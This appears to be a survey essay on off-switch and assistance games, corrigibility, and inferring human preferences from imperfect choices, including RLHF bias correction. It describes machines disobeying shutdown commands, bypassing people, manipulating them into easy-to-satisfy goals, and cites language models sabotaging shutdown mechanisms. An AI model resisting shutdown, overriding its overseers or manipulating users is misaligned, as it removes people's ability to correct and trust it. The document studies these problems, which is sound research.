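In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) set out to remove two convenient assumptions, normally distributed beliefs and Boltzmann errors. They model an error-prone person as a rational player whose utility function is drawn at random, so that she sometimes maximises her true utility and sometimes its negative. This can represent any error rate because, with only two options, every mistake is a choice of the worse one.

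In their analysis, the machine's decision depends on five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, the average gain G if it is good, the average loss L if it is bad, and the person's error rates in the two cases, e₁ for good actions and e₂ for bad ones. Deferring then beats acting if

(1 − p)(1 − e₂)L > p·e₁·G.

The left side is the expected loss she prevents, and the right side is the expected gain she gives up. Deferring must also beat switching off, which requires p(1 − e₁)G to exceed (1 − p)e₂L.

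A confident machine will still consult a fairly unreliable person if the machine's rare mistakes would be disastrous. Suppose it is 95 percent sure that an action will gain 10, but the action will lose 100 if the machine is wrong. If the person errs equally often whether the action is good or bad, the machine will defer to them at error rates of up to 34 percent, compared with 5 percent when the loss was also 10.

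The five numbers are less general than Wängberg and colleagues claim. Multiplying an average stake by an average error rate is exact only if the human's errors are unrelated to the size of the stake, both among good actions and among bad ones. A Boltzmann-rational person makes most of her errors when little is at stake, so the formula underestimates the value of deferring to her.

### Repeated rounds and the cost of asking

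The original game lasts one round, and the machine loses nothing by asking the person. The forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines what happens when either assumption fails. (An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off.) Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, the machine has two possible actions, and the person responds to the first proposal by telling it to switch off. If she is rational, her answer shows that the first action is harmful, but the second may still be valuable. Switching off would end the game, so the machine disobeys her, even though it accepts that the first action is harmful. It does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the second action in the next one.

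The post's remedy is to let her reply "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "switch off". If she wanted to hear other proposals she would say "wait", so "switch off" now means that no action is worth trying. However, a longer game also creates longer plans, which people find harder to judge. If her error rate rises with the length of the plan, the machine has more reason to ignore her. She could approve only plans that consult her before each simple step, but then a household robot would need permission to pick up a mug or rinse a plate. Simple steps can also be hard to judge. One reader pointed out that nobody can evaluate the individual bits of an AI's internet traffic.

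The disobedient machines in the post mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out an action the human has just rejected. The post therefore suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. This is somewhat reassuring about repeated rounds, but less so about human error, because a machine that doubts the human's judgement may go ahead without asking.

### Learning her preferences before deciding

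In the games so far, the machine's belief about U is given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also models how the machine learns that belief. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other acts on it. Here the person's message is a list of her preferences between pairs of options, such as two risottos made with different amounts of butter. The machine uses the list to estimate her utility function, then chooses between a new option, the status quo and deferring to her. Her comparisons and her final decision may both contain random errors.

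Their main theorem covers four cases and assumes that messages are free, that she reports her comparisons honestly, and that both players know the prior over her utility function and the size of her errors.

| | Machine certain of her utility | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational person** | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| **Error-prone person** | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected value is at least that of both alternatives |

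If asking lowers the payoff at all, the tie in the first cell disappears and a machine that is certain bypasses even a rational person. An uncertain machine asks only if the expected benefit exceeds this loss. In the earlier example, a loss of 0.01 would be enough to deter the machine that gained 0.004 from asking.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine received 30 noisy comparisons. Machines that kept a probability distribution over the person's utility sometimes deferred, but a machine that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never did. The researchers conclude that designers should avoid models that don't represent uncertainty. The simulated people followed the assumed error model exactly, so the simulations illustrate the theorem but don't test whether it would hold for real people.

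A person may also be unable to say which of two options is better. In one version of the game, she can't tell them apart if their utilities differ by less than some threshold. In another, she has several utility functions that may rank the options differently. The results are similar, but when neither option is better under every utility function, the theory often leaves the machine's choice undecided.

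The December 2025 extension, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), considers what happens if such a person has to choose anyway, as people usually do when they compare answers for RLHF. Suppose one hotel is better than another by 4 on quiet and worse by 3 on price. She means to weigh quiet and price equally, but the weight she puts on quiet varies around 0.5 from one choice to the next. If its standard deviation is 0.1, she picks the quieter hotel about 76 percent of the time. If the quieter hotel were also cheaper, she would pick it every time.

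A machine that assumes a person has a single utility function will treat her changes of mind as errors, and if it is certain of that function, it will never defer to her. The extension proves that if she can also answer "I can't compare these" and is rational, deferring to her is never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better by her standards. The proof assumes that she keeps the status quo unless the new option is better. It does not show whether people's preferences really are incomplete in this way.

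### Giving the shutdown command priority

The same paper adds an explicit shutdown instruction. The machine should never block a shutdown that the person has ordered or cause one that she hasn't, and its preferences about shutdown and about its tasks should be independent. Given this independence, the value of an outcome is the value of the shutdown setting plus the value of the task. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the machine can avoid both blocking ordered shutdowns and causing unordered ones for every task only if the value of shutting down depends on what she has ordered.

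A designer could add a fixed bonus for complying, but any finite bonus can be too small. If complying is worth 100 and each unfinished task is worth 30, the machine obeys when it has three tasks left and resists when it has four. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every outcome that includes it would be equally good and the machine couldn't choose between tasks. The proposed solution is a lexicographic utility, which ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. The machine compares compliance first and considers tasks only when compliance is equal.

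Ranking obedience first guarantees that the machine obeys even when it is sure the human is wrong, provided that she makes no mistake about the shutdown command itself. The machine then obeys because its designer chose that ranking, rather than because obeying serves her, as in the original game. Absolute priorities also handle risk badly. A machine with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive anywhere, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think a shutdown command is clear enough to avoid most such trouble, but they leave open how to build the ranking into a real system.

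They motivate this work with an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence over other instructions. These models weren't designed to play an assistance game, so the experiment is evidence that the problem is real but doesn't show whether any of these solutions works.

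### When the machine knows something she doesn't

A rational person can still decide badly if she lacks information. Garber and colleagues studied an off-switch game in which the person and the machine see different parts of the world, and found that the best policy can involve the machine bypassing her even though she is rational.

A small example shows why. Suppose a machine could install an update tonight. The person knows whether a restart would suit her, which adds 3 to the update's value or subtracts 3. The machine knows whether the update repairs a serious fault, which adds 5 or nothing. All four combinations are equally likely. If there is a serious fault, the update is worthwhile either way, so the machine should install it without asking. If there isn't, the machine should ask, because the right choice depends on whether a restart suits her. This policy yields an average value of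 3.25. If the machine always asked, she wouldn't know whether there was a fault. She would refuse whenever a restart didn't suit her, because the update would then be worth −0.5 on average, and the policy would yield only 2.75.

If the machine could tell her about the fault, asking her would work as well as acting on its own. But an advanced AI may know much that it can't easily explain. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that differing beliefs undermine their own guarantees as well as the original ones, and leave the problem to future work.

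### Two machines and an unreliable person

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, add a second machine. Each machine can take one of two actions or ask the person to choose for it. The person picks the better action for a machine with some fixed probability, rather than playing strategically. Dable-Heath et al. call the game corrigible if its only Nash equilibrium is for both machines to ask.

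When each machine's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, the result resembles the original game. Both machines ask the person when they are unsure enough of the payoffs and she is reliable enough. This changes when the machines may be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where their interests conflict and each one's best action depends on the other's. In part of the range that Dable-Heath and colleagues computed, one machine asks less often as the person becomes more reliable. The researchers don't explain this in detail, and the finding comes from particular payoffs, but it means a more reliable person doesn't always get more deference from a group of machines.

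They also study a machine that defends a computer network against an adversary. The person sees the adversary's move before advising the defender, and the adversary doesn't know that she is involved. The defender asks for her advice when asking has a higher expected payoff than either of its own two actions, given its beliefs about the payoffs, the adversary's policy and the probability p that she advises it correctly. If p is 1, the defender asks whenever it is uncertain which action is better. If p is one half, following her advice amounts to a coin toss between the two actions, which can't have a higher expected payoff than the better one. If p is 0, she always picks the worse action, so the defender never asks.

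### Is less deference a failure?

A defender of assistance games can reply that bypassing an unreliable person is often good for her. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time and she is wrong 30 percent of the time, acting on the ±10 proposal gives her 8 on average and deferring gives her 6. In 2017 Smitha Milli and colleagues showed more generally that when people give imperfect orders, a machine that infers what they want can serve them better than one that just obeys, so there is a trade-off between a machine's obedience and its value to its owner. They still advised erring on the side of obedience.

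The reply is correct if the machine knows its own error rate and hers. Suppose it knows that it is right 90 percent of the time but believes that she errs 30 percent of the time, when she actually errs 2 percent of the time. It acts and earns 8, when deferring would have earned 8.8. The loss is small and cannot exceed 1, because a machine that is right 90 percent of the time leaves her few mistakes to correct.

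The loss is larger if the machine is overconfident. Suppose it is 95 percent sure of its proposals but only half of them are good, and the person errs 10 percent of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 0 and deferring 4. The person would have caught most of the bad proposals, but the machine doesn't ask because it is overconfident.

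A wrong estimate of her error rate can also keep the machine overconfident. Suppose it receives her objections but is free to ignore them, and treats each as an independent judgement. If it correctly puts her error rate at 10 percent, one objection lowers its confidence that the action is good from 95 to 68 percent, and a second lowers it to 19 percent. If it puts the rate at 40 percent, it needs eight objections before it rates the action as more likely bad than good. If it puts the rate at 50 percent, her objections don't change its confidence at all.

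In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey makes a similar criticism of the off-switch results. He gives examples in which a programmer makes a mistake in specifying the possible reward functions, and the machine loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that human irrationality is mostly harmless if the machine knows exactly how the person is irrational, and that the real danger is a wrong model of the person or a wrong prior over her values.

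A designer could make the machine assume that the human is always right. It would then always defer, but it would also treat her mistakes as evidence of what she wants. If she accidentally approved a subtly harmful plan, it would infer that she wanted the harm. The machine also cannot simply count her errors, because an objection may mean that the proposal was bad or that she misjudged a good one, and telling these apart requires knowing what she wants.

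## Inferring preferences from imperfect choices

Reward inference means working out what someone wants from what they do or say. It requires a model of how people choose, because the same choice can come from a strong preference, a habit or a slip. A bias that the model leaves out can look like a preference, and can also hide a real preference for an option the person didn't choose.

Suppose a canteen serves meal B unless a customer asks for meal A. One customer values A over B by 0.5, but the default pulls her towards B as strongly as if B were worth 1 more. If she otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she picks A with probability

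1 / (1 + exp(−(0.5 − 1))) = 1 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.38.

A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule with no term for the default can fit the 38 percent only by estimating that B is worth 0.5 more than A. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to "A is better by 0.5" and "B is better by 0.5". After ten choices, six of them B, the false hypothesis is 2.7 times as probable as the true one under its model. After a hundred choices, 62 of them B, the ratio is about 160,000. An assistant that ordered for her on this basis would always bring the meal she likes less.

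A different β would not help, because for any β above zero, the rule implies that an option someone picks less than half the time is worth less. If the learner assumed a more careless customer, with β = 0.5, it would conclude that B is worth 1 unit more than the other option.

A better model has separate terms for the value difference d and the default's pull b. While B is the default, the logarithm of the odds that she picks A is d − b. Her choices give d − b = −0.5, which fits d = 0.5 and b = 1 but also d = −0.5 and b = 0. If the canteen then makes A the default, she picks it 82 percent of the time, so d + b = 1.5. Solving the two equations gives the correct values, d = 0.5 and b = 1.

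This solution assumes that the pull is equally strong in both directions and is not part of what she wants. But her choices would be the same if she disliked making special requests and getting B without a fuss really was better for her than asking for A.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, proved that this ambiguity is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). They even assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so more data could not help.

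For every possible reward function, some planner produces the observed policy. The proof is a single step: take the planner that outputs this policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all. For someone who always takes tea rather than coffee, three explanations fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|
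| Rational: picks the best option | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst option | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Coffee |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever it is worth | 0 for both | Either |

A second theorem shows that any policy a helper adopts has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most it could have earned. Suppose tea is worth 1 and coffee −1, or the other way round. A helper that always serves tea has a regret of either 0 or 2. One that ignores the person's behaviour and tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, which is the lowest any policy can guarantee.

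It is difficult to find a general rule that identifies absurd explanations of human behavior, such as that people systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. Nobody believes that explanation, so a worst case over every logically possible reward function may seem irrelevant, but giving all absurd explanations a low prior probability requires such a rule.

### Simplicity does not pick the right pair

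Preferring simple explanations often works in machine learning. Many curves pass through the same ten points, and the smoothest usually gives the best prediction of an eleventh. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference fails when used to infer an agent's planner and reward. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that expresses it.

Let H be the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour. Every compatible pair has to reproduce that behaviour too, so none can be much shorter than H. Three implausible pairs are barely longer:

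- The indifferent planner runs H, and the reward is always zero.
- The reward is 1 for whatever action H selects and 0 for every other action, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for the action H selects and 0 for every other action, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A realistic pair of planner and reward is longer because it also has to specify which of the person's actions were mistakes and how bad they were. Simplicity can't distinguish a realistic pair from its opposite either, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs.

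The argument assumes that information about her mistakes is hard to extract from H, but this could be false. Perhaps the shortest way to predict a person is to represent her goals and then apply her biases to them, in which case a few more lines of code might extract both. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that such a shortcut would undermine their theorem. But the implausible pairs can call the same program H, so the realistic pair would at best be about as simple as they are.

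### Assumptions that break the tie

The remaining option is to add an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and illustrate it with a spelling bee contestant who says a wrong letter, curses, blushes and looks at the floor. Most people would infer that she wanted to spell the word correctly. A machine can infer this only if it assumes that signs of embarrassment are evidence about her goals and not just more behaviour to predict.

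The assumption has to treat embarrassment as evidence of a mistake, because a machine that treated it as bad in itself might stop people from noticing their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of normative facts will be enough, because people largely agree about which behaviour is irrational. With such facts in place, simplicity becomes useful again. For example, it is simpler to suppose that most incidents of shame mean similar things.

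Weaker assumptions also rule out some candidates. If people do better than chance by their own standards, the anti-rational planner is impossible. If a default has no value of its own, the canteen can work out its customer's preference by switching the default.

Another option is to list the possible planners in advance. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues modelled agents walking through a grid of vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut shops. Some agents were rational apart from random noise. Others gave in to a doughnut shop when they came near it, and only some of these foresaw this when they chose their route. Each type had one version that knew which places were open and one that was unsure.

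Their program inferred both preferences and planner fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to the short list of possible planners, which had six entries, none of them anti-rational. Even so, some results took the form "either this agent is very noisy or it doesn't foresee temptation". An agent with a weak preference between restaurants behaves much like one with a stronger preference that chooses carelessly.

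### How much harm a wrong model does

Every practical model of human choice is wrong somewhere, but not every error changes the conclusions. A wrong β is often harmless if the person's true β is the same across all her choices. Suppose her β is 2 and the learner assumes 1. The learner will estimate every difference in value at twice its true size, but it will still rank options, and gambles between them, correctly. The error matters once the learner compares her estimated values with something on a different scale, such as the burden of asking her a question or another person's preferences.

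The problem is more serious if she chooses more carefully in some cases than in others. Suppose she values a quiet hotel over a noisy one by 1 but chooses hotels carelessly (β = 0.5), and values an aisle seat over a window seat by 0.4 but chooses seats carefully (β = 3). A learner that assumes β = 1 for both will estimate these differences at 0.5 and 1.2. If it can secure only one of the two for her, it will choose the aisle seat, even though the quiet hotel matters more to her.

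In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate determined exactly which departures from several standard models of human behavior a learner can tolerate. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule still finds the optimal policies if the person's most frequent action in each situation is the best one. The canteen customer violates this condition. If she instead valued A over B by 1.5, she would pick A 62 percent of the time despite the default, and the learner would rank the two correctly but misjudge how strongly she prefers A.

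Skalse and Abate also found that the standard models are not robust to a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future. For example, suppose someone turns down 10 today for 15 next year. An observer that believes she values next year's rewards at half their size will conclude that the later reward is worth more than 20. It could then give up far too much on her behalf to obtain it.

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed that even when a model of human behaviour is nearly correct, the reward inferred with it can be arbitrarily wrong in the worst case. They constructed tiny biases in behaviour that cause such errors, and also identified conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

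The Boltzmann rule shows how both results are possible. If people pick an option 39 percent of the time and the model predicts 38 percent, the estimated value changes by only 0.04 (with β = 1). If they pick an option once in a million choices and the model predicts once in a thousand, the probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the estimated value changes by 6.9. Inferred values are therefore most sensitive to small errors in predicted probability for options people almost never choose, which include most disasters.

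### Learning the biases from data

Introducing a podcast interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, Filan (2020) says that it is wrong to assume people pursue their goals optimally, but that designers can't specify how people fall short because nobody knows exactly how they do. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from demonstrations, using a neural network that could imitate many kinds of planning.

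Because of the ambiguity, they still needed an assumption. One version of their method gave the network some tasks with known rewards, so that it could learn the planner there and apply it to other tasks. Another started the network off as a nearly rational planner. Learning the planner could give better estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of flexibility.

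Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Dragan found in 2021 that known biases can also make behaviour more informative about a person's reward, while a wrong model of the biases can lead to poor estimates. Suppose two canteen customers make no random errors, and only one of them feels the pull of 1 towards B. If the customer without the pull asks for A, the observer learns only that she prefers it, but if the other customer asks for A, the observer learns that she prefers it by more than 1. An observer that doesn't know about the pull loses this extra information and will misread her whenever she stays with the default, B.

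In 2022, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dragan proposed a different fix, the Boltzmann policy distribution. The ordinary Boltzmann rule treats each choice as independent. If two routes around a table are equally good, it predicts that a person will go left half the time, even after she has gone left ten times. The policy distribution applies the exponential rule to whole policies. "Always left" and "always right" are both good policies, so both are fairly probable, and after a few observations of her going left, the model predicts that she will keep doing so. It predicted people's behaviour about as well as models trained to imitate them, with far less data. However, it requires the reward as an input, so it is suited to predicting a person whose goal is already clear.

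Other models trace mistakes to a particular stage of the decision. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) separates errors of planning, goals and action. Someone who plans only a few steps ahead may lock herself out because she didn't think about her keys. A person may also confuse her goal with a similar one, or do something she never planned. These errors lead to different predictions, because someone with a short planning horizon will make the same error whenever the consequences lie beyond it, while an error of action can happen anywhere.

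### People who forget

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a person who reasons perfectly from a faulty memory. In their simulated maze, an agent starts in a hallway with a room at the bottom and two exits at the top. An object in the room shows which exit is correct. The reward is larger the sooner the agent reaches that exit. At every step, each of its memories of the object has a probability θ of vanishing. (This θ is a property of memory. In assistance games the same letter stands for what the person wants.)

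The agent chooses the best policy for its own memory, and different values of θ produce recognisably different behaviour:

- At θ = 0, it looks at the object once and goes straight to the right exit.
- At θ = 0.4, it stays to look several times. A single memory survives three steps with a probability of only 22 percent, but if it has four such memories, at least one survives 62 percent of the time.
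- At θ = 0.7, it often forgets on the way and returns to check.
- At θ = 1, it doesn't visit the room at all and guesses.

An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude that the agent at θ = 0.7 likes the room, or that it moves at random.

Zhu and colleagues infer θ with a particle filter, a method that tracks many hypotheses at once. Each hypothesis combines a value of θ with a guess about what the agent remembers. After every move, the filter gives more weight to the hypotheses under which that move was likely. In runs with 11 possible values of θ from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.0087 after 100 steps, with 90 percent of the initial error eliminated by step 45. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the filter took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 because both lead to similar moves.

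They then trained an assistant that could remind the agent of what it had seen, for a small penalty, or tell it what to do, for a larger one. The assistant rarely intervened when θ was 0.3 or less. It gave more reminders and instructions to moderately forgetful agents, and relied more on instructions when θ was 0.9 or above, because such an agent would forget a reminder immediately.

No people took part, and the filter was given the maze, the reward and the way memories decay. With the reward known, only one number about the planner remained unknown, so the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe could not arise. An assistant for real users would also have to infer their goals.

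In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2023) infer both a person's preferences and her biases from how she responds to advice. In their model, she picks the best action she can think of, compares it with the assistant's suggestion, and switches with a probability given by the Boltzmann rule. For example, if her own idea for a day trip is worth 2 to her and the museum the assistant suggests is worth 3, then with β = 1 she accepts the museum 73 percent of the time. If she overestimates the journey and so believes the museum is worth only 1, she accepts it 27 percent of the time.

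An assistant with no model of such errors would conclude from her refusals that she dislikes museums. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant assigns probabilities to both explanations and chooses its advice partly to learn from her answer. In simulations of trip planning and stock management, it did better than an assistant that ignored biases and better than methods that first learned the reward and then made all the decisions themselves. An advisory assistant's mistakes matter less because the person can reject a bad suggestion. But the assistant still needs a list of possible biases and an accurate model of how people respond to advice.

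### People who are still learning what they like

Most reward inference methods assume that a person's policy stays the same while the machine observes her. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before she finds that she likes thrillers, so her early choices are poor evidence of her taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what a predictor can infer when she sees how much she enjoys each film but the predictor sees only her choices.

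The first assumption is only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks to zero. A predictor can then find her favourite option by simply assuming that whatever she chose last is best. Over T rounds, its total loss exceeds hers by at most 1.

They prove that nothing more is possible in general. Suppose she only ever watches thrillers. She may love thrillers and hate the rest, or she may like all genres equally, and in both cases she has no regret. The predictor can't determine which is true however long it observes her, so it has no basis for choosing what to offer if thrillers become unavailable.

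The result is different if she chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using estimates of her own enjoyment that become more accurate over time. She now sometimes picks options she likes less, and how often she does so indicates how much less she likes them. The predictor counts her choices and calculates

R(a) = (1/β) · [log p(a) − average of log p over all options],

where p(a) is the share of her choices that went to option a. If she has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 westerns, and β is 1, the estimates are about 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Only the differences matter, because adding a constant to every value would not change her choices.

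Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the predictor's average error shrinks towards zero if her own does. Her early experiments still count towards the average, but they make up a smaller share of it over time. The bound is weaker when she chooses some option very rarely, for the same reason that rare choices make a misspecified model fragile. The bound also requires the predictor to know β.

The paper is purely theoretical, and it expresses doubt that the Boltzmann rule captures the limits of human reasoning, since following the rule perfectly would require exact estimates of every option's value. A recommender could use the result only if people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise.

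### Cognitive bias in RLHF data

RLHF usually applies one β to every comparison by every annotator. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct for biases that affect only some comparisons. In a famous example of such a bias from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Annotators who made this mistake would train a model to repeat it.

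Their method uses a second language model as a judge. It sees the question, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets its own constant:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(θ − D))).

θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a choice with D = 0.2 has a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 has a β of 0.05. D depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, so an annotator who answers the Linda problem correctly keeps her full influence.

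The main experiment used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, and each question had a less biased and a more biased answer. Horter and colleagues simulated annotators by labelling the more biased answer as preferred in a set share of the comparisons, then trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on the labelled comparisons. Before this training, the model gave the less biased answer to 42.4 percent of the test questions.

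| Share of labels favouring the biased answer | Correct with β fixed at 1 | Correct with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Three quarters | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| Five sixths | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, and neither did random values. A constant β gives every label the same weight, so the answer with more labels always gets the higher learned reward. If three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the correct answer, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if its label has more than three times the β of each biased label.

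The same calculation shows that lowering β makes a comparison count for less but never reverses it. The method therefore could not help if every annotator fell for the Linda problem, because there would be no correct labels to favour. The canteen customer's case is more tractable because she sometimes asks for A, but the judge would have to recognise that the default caused her other choices.

Results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. The adjusted model beat the fixed-β model by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases the judge detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, but the gain was at most 1 point on the four where its accuracy was below 55 percent. The method's gains therefore seem to come mainly from the judge's existing ability to detect bias. The researchers also helped the judge by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse its scores wherever it was systematically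 wrong.

There is some evidence that the method also helps with other models and questions. Qwen3-8B improved from 45.8 to 60 percent, and scores on a general test of truthfulness hardly changed. On a second set of 205 questions, the method reached 49.2 percent, compared with 9 to 10 percent for a fixed β. But only 21 of those questions were used for testing, and the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

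All of these questions had an answer that the researchers could treat as correct. But much real feedback concerns tone, length or taste, where a judge that overrules the annotator may replace her preference with its own. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-established psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

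Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in 2024 with KTO, a training method named after Kahneman and Tversky that draws on their prospect theory. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. KTO trains a language model on single answers that people have marked as good or bad, instead of on comparisons. Its loss function passes each answer's score through an S-shaped curve around a reference point, with separate weights for good and bad answers. The aim is to produce answers that people with such a curve would value.

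KTO therefore builds a known distortion into its objective, while Horter and colleagues try to remove distortions from the data. Loss aversion could be part of what people want or a mistake they make in pursuing it. For the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave, feedback data can't show which it is, so whoever designs the loss function has to decide.

### The dispute over human models in assistance games

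Armstrong first raised these problems in a forum post about assistance games. He argued that the human model in such games is badly underspecified because it describes someone who knows her own reward and acts on it, perhaps with simple noise, and leaves out the rest of human irrationality. A machine with too narrow a set of models would treat people as if they matched whichever model fitted best. He also claimed that it would have a reason to manipulate them into confirming whatever goal was easiest to satisfy.

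Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, largely agreed with the first charge. He wrote that specifying how behaviour depends on preferences is very difficult, and he doubted that anyone would manage it. He rejected the second charge, arguing that a Bayesian machine treats a person's preferences as fixed before it first acts. If it understands that its own actions caused her to say something, it won't count the statement as evidence, and if it doesn't understand this, it has no reason to try to influence what she says.

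In another participant's example, a machine believes there is a 40 percent chance that a person likes heroin, which would make it worth 5 to her, and a 60 percent chance that she doesn't, which would make it worth −5. The machine also believes that she reports her preference correctly 80 percent of the time, whether or not she has taken the drug. Giving her heroin has an expected value of −1 and reveals nothing that asking wouldn't, so the machine doesn't give it to her.

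Armstrong answered that the machine could consider the stranger hypothesis that she likes heroin if someone has forced it on her. This fixed preference perfectly predicts her behaviour after the injection. His paper with Mindermann develops the idea. Suppose a machine is 99 percent sure of a person's ordinary goal, and leaving her alone is worth 10 under that goal. Manipulating her would be worth 9.95 under the ordinary goal and 20 if the strange hypothesis were true. The expected value of manipulation is then 0.99 × 9.95 + 0.01 × 20 = 10.05, so the machine manipulates her.

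Such an example needs a prior that gives the strange hypothesis significant probability and a manipulated goal that is very easy to satisfy. The example still meets Christiano's challenge, since the machine is Bayesian and the preference never changes. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong considers whether the machine could recognise manipulation and disregard what follows. He objects that a machine able to classify all its manipulative actions would already have solved the problem.

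Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* makes a point close to Armstrong and Mindermann's. In the "easy" problem, the machine has unlimited computing power and knows everything a person would do in any situation. The problem is still hard because a machine that only copies the person will copy her mistakes. Christiano says the difficulty is finding a better policy than hers. To do that, the machine has to know which of her actions were mistakes.

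In a later forum discussion, Shah argued that every model is misspecified, so a critic who says that a system might misbehave for this reason should show how it would misbehave and why that matters. He agreed that some assumptions are false, especially the assumption that people's goals never change. His critic replied that designers use the model of a person as an agent both in their own thinking and inside the machine. Designers can revise their own model when it fails, the critic argued, but the machine can revise its model only if they have built it to do so.

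Critics had already described specific failures. In one, a person wants to solve a puzzle but can't do it without a hint. When she gives up, a machine that assumes she plays optimally infers that she never wanted to solve it, so it withholds hints if giving them carries any penalty. In another, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A when she sees them in pairs, but picks C most often when she sees all three. A machine that must determine whether B or C is better shows her only those two, because showing all three carries a slightly higher penalty. She chooses B, and the machine becomes confident that B is best.

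Both examples describe a particular harm, as Shah asked, although they are only thought experiments. They also depend on a machine that keeps assuming the person will play optimally even when it can predict that they won't. Shah accepts the criticism for a machine that literally carries out the optimal policies of an assistance game. But he doesn't see why it would apply to intelligent AI systems by default, and he thinks a system that is motivated to help people and competent enough to do so could add some value without causing massive harm.

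## Preference games: language-model policies competing for human approval

In a preference game, two language-model policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the other's. Researchers turned to these games because RLHF usually gives every answer a single score, and no set of scores can represent cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

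### One score per answer

The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer y a score r(y) and predicts choices between two answers with the two-option Boltzmann rule, using the scores as values and setting β to 1. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C, and the model predicts that most people will prefer A to C. Suppose, however, that people choose among three answers like this:

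| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A wins** | – | 60% | 20% |
| **B wins** | 40% | – | 70% |
| **C wins** | 80% | 30% | – |

Suppose most people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores rank the answers by their total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, suppose A wins 80 in total, while B and C win 110 each. B and C then share the top score, and A scores 0.41 lower. The fitted model predicts that B and C are evenly matched and that each beats A 60 percent of the time, even though people clearly prefer B to C and also prefer A to B.

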